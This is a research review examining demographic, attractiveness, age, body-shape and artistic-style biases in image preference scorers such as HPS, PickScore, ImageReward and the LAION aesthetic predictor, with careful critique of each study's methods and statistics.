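The two studies have conflicting results for White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest, while Cai and colleagues found that White people had the lowest share with HPSv2.0 and a below-average share with HPSv2.1.

A difference in version can't be the whole explanation. Abdel Magid and colleagues call their scorer just HPS and cite the HPSv2 paper, but neither release favoured White people in the FLUX pictures. The images and prompts are more likely causes. One study scored mainly portraits and people at work against short prompts about jobs and character, while the other scored scenes of activities against longer descriptions that also specified the setting. The categories also differ. The seven-group scheme separates East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, whereas a single Asian category may combine these groups or leave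 some out.

Neither result shows how HPS treats White people in general. The same researchers' optimisation experiments, described later, support the ranking results. In those experiments, optimising images for HPS and ImageReward scores often changed the people pictured until a classifier labelled them White. But those experiments share some of the first study's choices, including short prompts about occupations. The best check would be to score the FLUX pictures and the three matched collections with both releases, using both kinds of prompt.

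The gender results are easier to reconcile. HPS ranked White men above White women in the matched collections, and HPSv2.0 did the same in the FLUX pictures, by 0.61 standard deviations. HPSv2.1 ranked the women slightly higher, so a finding about one release doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

### What MJ-Bench measures

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, tested scorers and vision-language models as judges of generated images, with bias as one of four topics. They started from existing photographs and generated pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. They then edited the pictures to vary the person's age, race and gender and, for occupations, nationality and religion. This gave more than a thousand combinations for each occupation. They define an unbiased judge as one that gives every version the same score.

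A higher value on each of the three measures means more equal scores. Accuracy is the share of image pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. The normalised dispersion score is one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The Gini-based equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Dispersion score | Equality score |
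|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 61.4% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 76.3% | 86.9% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0% | 77.9% | 87.6% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 73.7% | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 31.0% | 66.5% | 81.1% |

On these figures, PickScore is the most biased of the five and the aesthetic predictor the least. The ranking is weak evidence, because all three measures depend on a scorer's scale. For example, a scorer whose outputs have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 has a dispersion score of 95%. Subtracting 17 from every output would leave all its choices between images unchanged but lower its dispersion score to 67%. A fixed threshold has a similar problem, since a score difference of 0.1 may be trivial for one scorer and large for another.

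A scorer can also do well in the bias test by failing to distinguish between pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7b, a small vision-language model, had the highest accuracy in that test, 83.7%. But in the benchmark's test of fit with the prompt, it chose the better image only 50.8% of the time when it didn't give a tie, about the same as chance. Chen and colleagues found that PickScore separates good images from bad ones by wider margins than the other scorers, which may partly explain its low result in the bias test.

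These measures would not show which groups a scorer favours, even if they were scaled perfectly. A scorer that always favoured young White men and one that always favoured older Black women could get identical results. The edits add uncertainty too, because a picture can usually suggest nationality or religion only through clothes, symbols or surroundings. MJ-Bench shows that these scorers give different scores to edited versions of the same picture, but its summary figures can't confirm or refute the rankings by race.

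### Skin tone

Race and skin tone are different variables. Two Black women can have very different skin tones, and a Latino man and a White man can have the same one. A scorer could give higher scores to lighter skin within every racial group even if every group has the same average score. Its scores could also differ by race because of hair or face shape.

None of these three studies varies skin tone separately from race, so they can't establish whether any of the scorers favours lighter skin. Abdel Magid and colleagues explored using skin-tone classification to label people in generated images but set it aside because the estimates were highly sensitive to lighting and shading, and because skin tone leaves out other features such as hair texture.

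Brightness would also complicate a direct test. Darker skin makes a close-up portrait darker overall, so a scorer that gives brighter pictures higher scores could mark it down even if it had learned no association with race. A researcher would need to change the skin tone while keeping the face and lighting the same, and then separately change only the brightness of the picture.

HPS and ImageReward rank Asian subjects last. A simple preference for lighter skin would probably put Black subjects last instead, so skin tone is unlikely to explain the whole order, though it may still contribute to their scores.

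## Attractiveness, age and body shape

Portraits of two people of the same race, gender and skin tone can get different scores because one face is more attractive. Mannering and colleagues illustrate this with two generated portraits. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, for an attractive face, then blurred the image and asked GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model from OpenAI, to restore it as an unattractive face. The first portrait has misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin, while the second has no obvious flaws. But with the neutral prompt "a photo of a face", ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the first portrait higher. PickScore's scores differed by 0.49, which means it predicts that a person would choose the first portrait 62% of the time.

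The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about portraits in general. To get broader evidence, they ran an experiment with human raters and then tested the scorers on thousands of edited faces.

### How attractiveness affects human rankings

The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the responses of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four portraits, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the portraits as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other two came from a generator that produces faces in that collection's style. Participants also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

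The deception let the researchers compare two real photographs. Neither contains a generator's mistakes, so someone judging only fidelity should have little reason to rank the more attractive face higher. For each set, the researchers subtracted the participant's attractiveness rating for the lower-ranked photograph from the rating for the higher-ranked one, then averaged these differences for each participant. The averages tended to be above zero under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006), and were larger under the aesthetic one (p = 0.028).

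Participants who ranked attractive faces first for aesthetic preference were following the instruction. The higher fidelity rankings for attractive faces are better evidence of bias, because attractiveness has nothing to do with whether a picture looks real. This pattern resembles the halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. Participants also ranked faces higher if they found them trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect.

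Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it as more attractive to be consistent. Flattering light could also make both the face more attractive and the photograph better. None of the real photographs has CelebA-HQ's "blurry" label, but that rules out only one kind of flaw. The researchers tested the effect of the wording only in the direction they expected. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this finding needs a larger study to confirm it.

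### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from the participants' choices to estimate how this tendency could affect a ranking of image generators. They used Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more for beating a higher-rated opponent. Both sides started at 1,500 points, and the researchers averaged the results of 10,000 runs, each with the matches in random order.

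The comparison was between the less attractive real photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of matches. They led by 131 points with the aesthetic instruction and still led by 117 with the fidelity instruction, even though every opponent was a real photograph.

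The researchers then reversed the selection, matching the more attractive real photographs (63.5) against the less attractive generated faces (53.7). The real photographs led by only 12 points, or about 52% of matches, partly because the two sides now differed in attractiveness by 10 points instead of 34. The four averages also imply that participants found the generated faces about 12 points more attractive overall than the real ones. Comparing all the pictures would therefore probably have helped the generator too.

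The reported standard errors of about 0.6 points measure variation between simulation runs and leave out the much larger uncertainty from having only 47 participants. The researchers present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability and do not claim to measure distortion on an existing leaderboard. LMArena users write their own prompts, many of which presumably don't involve faces, so a generator that draws more attractive people would gain less there than in the simulation.

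### Editing one attribute at a time

CelebA-HQ has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "attractive". Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can redraw a picture with one attribute strengthened or weakened. They made four edits of random strength for each attribute on each portrait, producing 16,000 images. They then scored the images, using the prompt "a photo of a face" for the scorers that require one, and calculated the correlation between each scorer's output and the strength of each edit. The table lists the five strongest correlations for each scorer. A negative number means strengthening the attribute tended to lower the score, and a blank cell means the attribute is outside that scorer's top five.

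| Attribute | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | MPS | ImageReward | CLIP | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.30 | | |
| Young | 0.56 | | 0.37 | | | | |
| Chubby | | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.46 | | | |
| Double chin | | | | −0.35 | | | |
| Oval face | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | | | | |
| Arched eyebrows | 0.52 | | | 0.32 | | | 0.32 |
| Bushy eyebrows | | 0.48 | 0.38 | | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
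| Pointy nose | | | | 0.49 | | | 0.35 |
| Rosy cheeks | | 0.41 | | | | | |
| Narrow eyes | | | | | −0.39 | | |
| Mouth slightly open | | | | | −0.27 | | |
| Lipstick | 0.51 | | | | | −0.31 | |
| Heavy makeup | | | | | | −0.33 | |
| Necklace | | | | | −0.34 | −0.27 | |
| Earrings | | | | | | | 0.34 |
| Blond hair | | | | | | | 0.37 |
| Moustache | | | | | | | −0.31 |
| Male | | | | | | 0.28 | |

"Attractive" comes first for four of the five preference models, though only narrowly for MPS. A correlation of 0.68 means that the strength of the edit accounts for about 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores across those 400 images, even though they show 100 different people. The correlation indicates how reliably the score rises, but not by how many points. The comparison between attributes also depends on the editing model, since an edit that barely changes the picture can't change the score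 much.

An edit may change traits other than the one it is meant to change. The editing model learned what "attractive" looks like from CelebA-HQ's labels, so if people applied that label mostly to young women with makeup, strengthening it would tend to add youth and makeup too. PickScore's five strongest correlations could partly reflect one such set of traits that change together. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee that only attractiveness changes.

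The experiment also provides some evidence on skin tone, because "pale skin" is one of the 40 attributes. It isn't in the top five for any scorer, so its correlation is no stronger than 0.27 for ImageReward or 0.32 for MPS. The fifth correlation for PickScore is 0.51, so its correlation with pale skin could still be substantial, either positive or negative.

People who use these scorers usually write longer prompts than "a photo of a face", so the researchers repeated the attractiveness test with an empty prompt, a template that named the edited attribute, and a description of each image written by Google's language model Gemma 4. The descriptions tended to weaken the correlation but eliminated it only for ImageReward. Prompts may offer even less protection when a program optimises images for a score. Optimising for HPSv2.1 can override an explicit request for an unattractive face, as a later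 section describes.

### Where the effect comes from

PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as versions of CLIP, but "attractive" isn't among plain CLIP's five strongest correlations, so its correlation there is at most 0.27 in absolute value. Mannering and colleagues conclude that the pattern emerges from preference training, and their experiment with raters suggests how. The comparison is only approximate for PickScore, which started from an OpenCLIP model, because the control they cite is OpenAI's original CLIP. But HPSv3, which is built on Qwen2-VL instead of CLIP, has the same pattern, so a peculiarity of one CLIP version is unlikely to explain it.

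The LAION aesthetic predictor is less useful as a control because it learned from human ratings of images, although the researchers include it as a scorer not trained on human preferences. Its result suggests that training on human ratings doesn't always produce a strong preference for attractive faces. One reason may be that most of its training images came from themed photography contests.

The researchers see no pattern in the LAION predictor's correlations, but the predictor may favour faces that look more feminine. Blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows are probably more common in CelebA-HQ's pictures of women, and moustaches are found almost entirely on men. A preference for feminine faces would fit Taylor and colleagues' audit, which, according to Mannering and colleagues, found that the predictor scores images of women higher than images of men. CLIP's correlations suggest the opposite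 preference, with lower scores for makeup and higher scores for "male". However, CLIP slightly favoured women in the scenes that Cai and colleagues generated, so its preference seems to vary with the images and prompts.

ImageReward may differ because its annotators' instructions left little room for personal taste. Mannering and colleagues add that the annotators described each image and rated its quality numerically before ranking it, which may have slowed them down and focused them on quality. In the experiment with raters, people who took longer tended to favour attractive faces less, though this result was not statistically significant.

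This explanation is plausible but rests on one scorer. ImageReward also has a different backbone, BLIP, and was trained on different images. It still has preferences about faces. Its strongest correlation is a penalty for narrow eyes, which may be related to Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding that it ranks Asian subjects lowest, though the attribute could also capture squinting. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could collect choices about the same images under both kinds of instruction and train the same model on each set.

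The generators that made the training images may also have contributed to the bias. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,200 portraits made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the generators used for Pick-a-Pic. The prompts combined a race and gender with words such as "attractive", "happy" or "unintelligent". In CLIP's vector space, faces generated with positive words tended to be closer to the "attractive" faces, and those generated with negative words closer to the "unattractive" ones. The link was strongest for Asian and Black women and inconsistent for White people. If a generator tends to show attractive people as happy, a rater who chooses smiling faces will also choose attractive ones, and the preference model can learn both preferences.

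Doh and colleagues also found that portraits from prompts without any such word were generally closer to the "unattractive" faces. This suggests that the generator didn't make everyone conventionally beautiful by default. But they measured everything with CLIP, and caution that CLIP's biases may have affected the results.

### Real photographs

The scorers could be responding to picture quality rather than attractiveness if the editing model draws attractive faces more cleanly, perhaps because it was trained on so many of them. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models trained partly on real photographs, on two collections of real faces, CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500. Each face in SCUT-FBP5500 has a beauty rating from 1 to 5. Attractiveness correlated with the HPSv3 score at 0.35 in both collections.

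At that level, attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. This is much less than in the editing experiment, as expected, because real photographs also differ in pose, lighting and background. Part of the 0.35 could therefore come from better photographs of attractive people. Celebrity portraits are often professional, and the most flattering ones may also be the best lit.

The researchers then used a LASSO regression to predict HPSv3's scores from all 40 CelebA-HQ attribute labels at once. LASSO penalises the size of each attribute's weight, and as the penalty rises, it removes attributes that add little to the prediction. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63. The last two attributes removed before it, "wearing hat" and "oval face", were removed at 0.25.

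In a LASSO with standardised attributes, the last one left is always the one with the highest simple correlation with the score, so the fact that the "attractive" label survives longest adds little by itself. The gap between it and the next attribute is more informative, because it means that once the regression has used "attractive", none of the other 39 attributes improves the prediction nearly as much. "Young" and "chubby" are not among the five longest survivors, possibly because "attractive" already carries most of their information. When attributes overlap, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others, so the result doesn't show which of them affects HPSv3's scores. The same paper proposes removing the part of a score associated with attractiveness, and a later section compares this correction with others.

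Attractiveness labels reflect the tastes of the people who assign them. The two collections have separate labels, so their agreement at 0.35 is somewhat reassuring. A larger panel wouldn't completely solve the problem, because averaging removes individual quirks but keeps the tastes that raters share. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), which compares multimodal language models with people as judges of beauty, uses ratings from 2,513 people. They were about 27 years old on average, and two-thirds of the 102 faces they judged were White. Using a model instead of human raters isn't a solution, since the paper reports that the models systematically overrate attractiveness.

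### Age

The evidence on age comes mostly from the same editing experiment. The label "Young" has the second-highest correlation for PickScore, at 0.56, and the fifth-highest for HPSv3, at 0.37. It is outside the top five for HPSv2.1 and MPS, so its correlations there are at most 0.41 and 0.32, respectively. These figures suggest that at least two preference models give higher scores to younger faces. Because the label is yes-or-no, they don't show at what age the scores begin to fall.

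Better tests would be fairly easy to run, because suitable images already exist. The synthetic faces in CausalFace vary in age, but Abdel Magid and colleagues' regression has terms only for race and gender. For MJ-Bench, Chen and colleagues edited images to show people in three age groups, but their summary measures combine age with the other attributes. Scoring these images again and averaging by age group would show the direction and size of any gap. It would also show whether the gap is larger for women, which the correlations for single attributes can't show.

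A scoring model that favoured youth would be rating images that already show mostly young people. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite. The prompts described people's appearance in positive, negative or neutral terms. Women and non-binary people who often use social media then rated 1,200 of the images, chosen to balance the three kinds of description. They placed 74% of the people pictured in a younger age group and judged that 86.5% had lighter skin. Because the sample was balanced, positive prompts can't explain most of this skew.

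### Body shape and disability

The clearest results for body shape are the correlations between "chubby" and the scores from HPSv2.1 (−0.58), MPS (−0.46) and HPSv3 (−0.45). MPS also gives lower scores to faces with a stronger "double chin". Neither attribute is in PickScore's top five, but even a correlation of −0.5 would have been too weak to make that list.

The CelebA-HQ pictures behind these numbers are close-up portraits, so strengthening "chubby" mainly makes the cheeks and jaw fuller. "Oval face" raises the score with HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, so both scores may depend on the outline of the face. It is reasonable to expect lower scores for heavier bodies too, but clothing, pose and distance from the camera could easily change the result.

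No one appears to have published a test of how PickScore, ImageReward, MPS or the HPS series score whole bodies of different weights, or people with visible disabilities. Researchers have studied these subjects mainly in generators. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) and *Disability Representations* (2024) examine how generators depict disabled people. Safety filters can also remove a picture of a heavier person before any scorer ranks it. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), "an obese person" was among the prompts that five image services censored most. Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Image Ultra classified the resulting images as unsafe for work.

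The scorer in *HumanAesExpert* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was built specifically for pictures of people and rates body shape by design. Liao and colleagues had 368 trained volunteers collect about 50,000 photographs and rate them on 12 dimensions, including body shape and facial skin tone. The model predicts each rating, and one component combines them into an overall score. In discussing one low-scoring picture, Liao and colleagues say that the man's facial features look less distinct "due to his heavier build", although a rating for body shape doesn't have to reward thinness. A developer who used this scorer to select pictures would be selecting partly by body shape, even unintentionally.

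Testing the general-purpose scorers on whole bodies would require reliable labels for body type, which are hard to get automatically. *EquiSteer* (2026) presents a method for making generated people more varied, and uses CLIP to classify them as slim, average or heavy. By CLIP's labels, the method reduced the imbalance in pictures from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, by 31%. By the labels of GPT-4o, which agreed well with human judges, the reduction in the same pictures was 62%. Human labels would avoid the errors of automatic ones, but it would still be difficult to match pictures so that they differ only in the trait being tested. Clothes fit differently on a heavier body, and a wheelchair changes a person's pose and how much of the frame they fill.

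## Western art, realism and other favoured styles

A score also depends on features of the picture unrelated to the person in it, such as its style. A scorer may rate a press photograph, an oil painting and a cubist collage of the same woman very differently. If developers use that scorer to filter training data, its bias toward certain styles affects which kinds of art a generator learns from.

The most detailed evidence on style comes from Taylor and colleagues, who audited the LAION aesthetic predictor on three collections: LAION's own dataset of about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had rated 4.5 or more, images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and paintings from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. In each collection, they mainly compared the images that scored at least 6.5 with the rest.

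### Captions above and below 6.5

For the web images, they calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The two things here are a word in the caption and a score of at least 6.5:

PMI = log [ P(score ≥ 6.5, given the word) / P(score ≥ 6.5) ]

About 625,000 of the 1.2 billion images, or one in 1,920, scored 6.5 or more. Of these, 15,706 have a caption containing "woman" or "women". If 20 million captions in the whole collection contained either word, about 10,400 of their images would reach that score at the general rate. The actual number is 1.5 times as high, which gives a PMI of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. The 20 million is only an example, but this search term did have the highest PMI of all the identity terms in the audit.

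Captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims passed the threshold less often than average, while those that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often. The search terms for Latino people and for "white" both had a PMI of −0.95, so captions with these words passed at 39% of the general rate if the logarithm is natural, or 52% if it is base 2. The top group has 102 captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary", so the results for the rarest words are very uncertain.

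Captions with words for Asian or African people did better than those with words for European people. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may rate pictures of Asian and African people more highly, or that captions seldom mention whiteness because their writers treat it as the default. A third possibility is that many of the matching words don't describe people. "White" is often a colour, "African" can refer to an elephant or a savannah, and "Christian" is also a first name. A person detector like the one Girrbach and colleagues used could show how many of these images contain people.

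"Woman" is less ambiguous, but this result doesn't show that the predictor would rate a portrait of a woman above a matching portrait of a man, because the two groups of images come from different kinds of websites. The most common sources in the full collection are mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Among images scoring above 6.5, sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are much more common. If artists depict women more often than shops do, a preference for artists' work would raise the PMI of "woman" even if gender had no effect on the score. Comparing captions within a single website would reduce this problem.

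The full collection is also an incomplete baseline, because it excludes the images that scored below 4.5, about half of LAION's images with English captions. If captions mentioning women were unusually common among the excluded images, the predictor's overall effect on images with such captions would be smaller than the PMI suggests.

### High scores at the Metropolitan Museum

The museum's records list each object's department, medium and artist, so they are better evidence about art than captions are. Of the museum's 249,351 images, only 177 scored at least 6.5. They show 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a piece of stained glass and a tempera painting. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177 works. None of the 177 came from the departments of African, Oceanian and ancient American art, Islamic art, Egyptian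 art or ancient West Asian art.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor scores Western art higher than art from most of the rest of the world. The departments differ greatly in size, so rates are more informative than counts. The table gives the rates for 12 of the 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21.1%) | 35 (1.53%) |
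| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) | 15 (0.22%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.71%) | 13 (0.02%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 60 (0.20%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) | 49 (0.40%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 (0.003%) |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 (0.01%) | 0 |
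| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.11%) | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 1 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

Works in European Paintings score above 6.5 nearly eight times as often as works in Asian Art. But works in Asian Art do so about 74 times as often as those in European Sculpture and Decorative Arts. Greek and Roman art, which many Western historians treat as the foundation of their tradition, has the lowest median score of any department.

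The four departments with no high-scoring images look much less unusual when compared with European sculpture. Together they have 38,607 images, with none above 6.5 and 19 above 6. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts has about the same number of images, with one above 6.5 and 12 above 6. If the predictor treated the four departments as it treats European sculpture, it would on average score about one of their images above 6.5, and there would be about a 36% chance that it scored none that high. Their absence from the top group is therefore very weak evidence of bias against their cultures.

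A preference for flat pictures over objects would explain most of this pattern. The predictor learned mainly from contest photographs. For a bowl or statue, it rates the museum's photograph, which often shows the object alone against a plain background. Medium and culture are confounded because European Paintings contains only paintings, while Asian Art also includes ceramics and sculpture, and the African and ancient departments consist largely of objects.

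### Comparing within one medium

A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing European paintings with Chinese, Indian and Persian ones, or bronze figures from Italy with those from Benin. If the gaps mostly disappeared, medium would be the better explanation. If European paintings still scored much higher than Chinese ones, the difference would come from something about European painting itself, such as its subjects, materials or way of showing depth. The museum already records each object's medium, so this would require no new images.

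The published counts hint at a cultural gap among paintings. Asian Art has exactly 60 high-scoring images, which is also the number of high-scoring Japanese woodblock prints. If these are the same images, no Chinese, Korean or Indian painting in the department reached 6.5. At the European Paintings rate, about 15 of every 1,000 would. A count of zero among several thousand paintings would be hard to explain by medium alone. But format could explain part of the gap, because CLIP's standard processing crops a picture to its central square and would cut off most of a long scroll.

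*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a related comparison, using scored critiques of artworks that 15 models wrote. Critiques of Chinese art scored 0.74 standard deviations lower than critiques of Western art, and 0.93 lower among landscapes alone, so differences in subject matter don't explain the gap. However, writing a good critique takes knowledge of the art that giving a beauty score doesn't require. Chinese and Western landscapes also often differ in medium.

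### Differences within Western painting

The third collection has 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. It is therefore of little use for studying how the predictor treats other cultures, but it shows how widely scores vary within Western painting.

| Group | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 (11.7%) |
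| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 (4.9%) |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 (3.8%) |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 (4.9%) |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 (5.9%) |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 (0.5%) |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 (97%) |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 (99%) |
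| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

The median scores for cityscapes and abstract paintings differ by 1.03 points, more than the 0.80 between the museum's departments of European Paintings and Asian Art. Only one of Picasso's 762 works passed the threshold, though he is as much a part of Western art as Cortès, a French painter of city streets. "Western bias" is therefore too broad a term for what the predictor favours.

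Two artists, Cortès and Blanchard, account for much of the result for cityscapes. Together they have 376 works that score above 6.5. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, those 376 make up 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes. Without the two artists, the share of cityscapes scoring above 6.5 would then fall from 11.7% to about 4%, close to the share for landscapes.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism, but a preference for recognisable views and people in ordinary settings fits some of the scores better. The low scores for cubist and abstract work do support photorealism. However, impressionist paintings, with their loose brushwork, have a slightly higher median than realist ones. Hokusai's prints, which use outlines and areas of flat colour, score very well. Dalí painted many impossible scenes in precise detail,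 but none of his works reached 6.5.

*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) reports a further counterexample, in which the LAION predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. This is much weaker evidence than the audit, because the developers of that image generator chose a few pictures to expose the predictor's biases and were presenting a competing scorer. They attribute the high scores to training data from communities that make AI images, but such images were only about a third of the predictor's training set.

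### The imperial, realist and male gazes

Taylor and colleagues interpret their results using the art-historical concept of the "gaze", which refers to the assumptions about the viewer in an image or a way of judging images. They argue that the predictor reproduces three such gazes.

They use "imperial gaze" to mean judging all art by white, Western tastes. They explain the high scores for Japanese prints, which might seem to contradict this, by pointing to Western artists' long fascination with "eastern" art. The explanation is plausible, since Hokusai and Hiroshige were popular with European collectors and painters in the nineteenth century. But it also makes the claim harder to test, because both low and high scores for Asian art could then count as support. One test would be to compare these prints with Japanese works that Western collectors ignored. If the argument is right, the ignored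 works should score lower, even within the same medium.

The medium confound weakens the claim that the predictor responds to culture directly, but it doesn't remove the concern about exclusion. A filter that favours painting will discard most images of masks, carved figures and metalwork. Whatever the reason for the low scores, traditions whose major works take these forms will lose more than those known mainly for paintings. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with their own categories, since the museum's single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania derives from the colonial category of "primitive art".

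The realist gaze has the most direct support in the scores. For centuries, Western critics judged art by how well it imitated nature, and modern artists broke with that standard, often by borrowing from less realistic non-Western art. Penalising abstraction therefore lowers the scores of both modern art and the non-Western art it drew on. Taylor and colleagues compare the predictor's taste to the Degenerate Art Exhibition, where the Nazi government encouraged visitors to mock modern art. The predictor and the exhibition disfavour similar art, but nothing suggests that LAION's founder wanted to discredit anyone's work.

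Taylor and colleagues base their discussion of the male gaze on the critic John Berger's argument that Western paintings of women assume a male viewer whom the picture should flatter. They connect this with the high PMI for "woman" and with the founder's reliance on his own taste when he built the predictor. WikiArt's nudes don't fit this argument well, because only three of 1,923 scored at least 6.5. However, many of them may be in modern styles that the predictor rates low anyway, so comparing nudes and portraits by the same artists would be a fairer test. Taylor and colleagues don't treat greater inclusion as a benefit to women, and they warn that filling training data with images of women could worsen harms such as AI-generated sexual images.

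### Deliberately unconventional pictures

Unlike the LAION predictor, preference models receive the prompt, so they could allow for a request for an abstract or ugly picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether an explicit request changes the models' scores.

Researchers took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that viewers usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. Ten generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. A larger vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, decided which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. Each scorer then rated both pictures against the rewritten prompt.

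CLIP gave the better-fitting picture the higher score in 91.3% of pairs, compared with 85.1% for PickScore, 76.2% for ImageReward, 70.6% for MPS and 56.5% for HPSv2.1. HPSv3 did so in only 38.1% of pairs, so it usually gave the higher score to the conventional picture, which the prompt did not describe.

In most pairs the unconventional picture was the right answer, so a scorer that favoured such pictures regardless of the prompt would also have done well. CLIP's result may therefore overstate how well it matched pictures to prompts. The test still shows how often the preference models chose a polished picture over the one that fit the prompt. Guo and colleagues attribute this to preference training, and ImageReward's result supports them, since BLIP, the model it was built on, got 96.5% right. HPSv3 can't be checked in the same way because the comparison doesn't include Qwen2-VL, the model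 it was built on.

HPSv3's developers may have filtered unusual tastes out of its training data. Guo and colleagues point out that annotators first had to agree with professional artists on 80% of choices, and that the developers kept only image pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This process would seldom keep pictures that divide people, and in AVA such pictures tended to be unconventional.

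Guo and colleagues respond to the objection that a quality scorer should penalise flaws such as blur and bad lighting. They argue that clarity is the only one of their 12 dimensions that might count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often blur a picture on purpose to show movement or emotion. They accept that the preference models are doing what their developers intended. The disagreement is about what a score should mean when a user's request conflicts with general taste. A developer can defend HPSv3's ranking as a safe default, but it is hard to defend as a measure of whether a picture matches the user's request.

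### Sad faces, old photographs and real paintings

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues generated happy pictures and used an image editor to change only the emotion, making sad, angry and fearful versions. They then scored the pictures against prompts that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one 44% of the time for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. ImageReward did better, at 77%, 49% and 55%, and BLIP reached 95%, 79% and 96%. Only the happy pictures were unedited, so some of the bias towards them could be a bias towards unedited images. Starting from a sad picture and editing it to look happy would test this.

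Another test of HPSv3 used 2,928 contest photographs with deliberate effects such as film grain. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, even though the prompt described the effect. Most scores fall between 0 and 15, so this gap is very large. But the clean pictures were all AI-generated and the others were all photographs from 2012 or earlier, so the average may include a preference for newer or generated images. The variation between effects is better evidence of a bias against the effects themselves, because a general preference for generated images wouldn't explain it. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of damaged or ageing film and about 8 for deliberate blur.

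Guo and colleagues scored about 10,000 paintings from *LAPIS* (2025), a dataset for studying individual taste. The average HPSv3 score was 5.86, which would put human painters tenth out of 12 on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images can score 10 to 15. BLIP matched the paintings with their captions almost perfectly, and Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that scorers can identify what a painting shows but still give it a low score.

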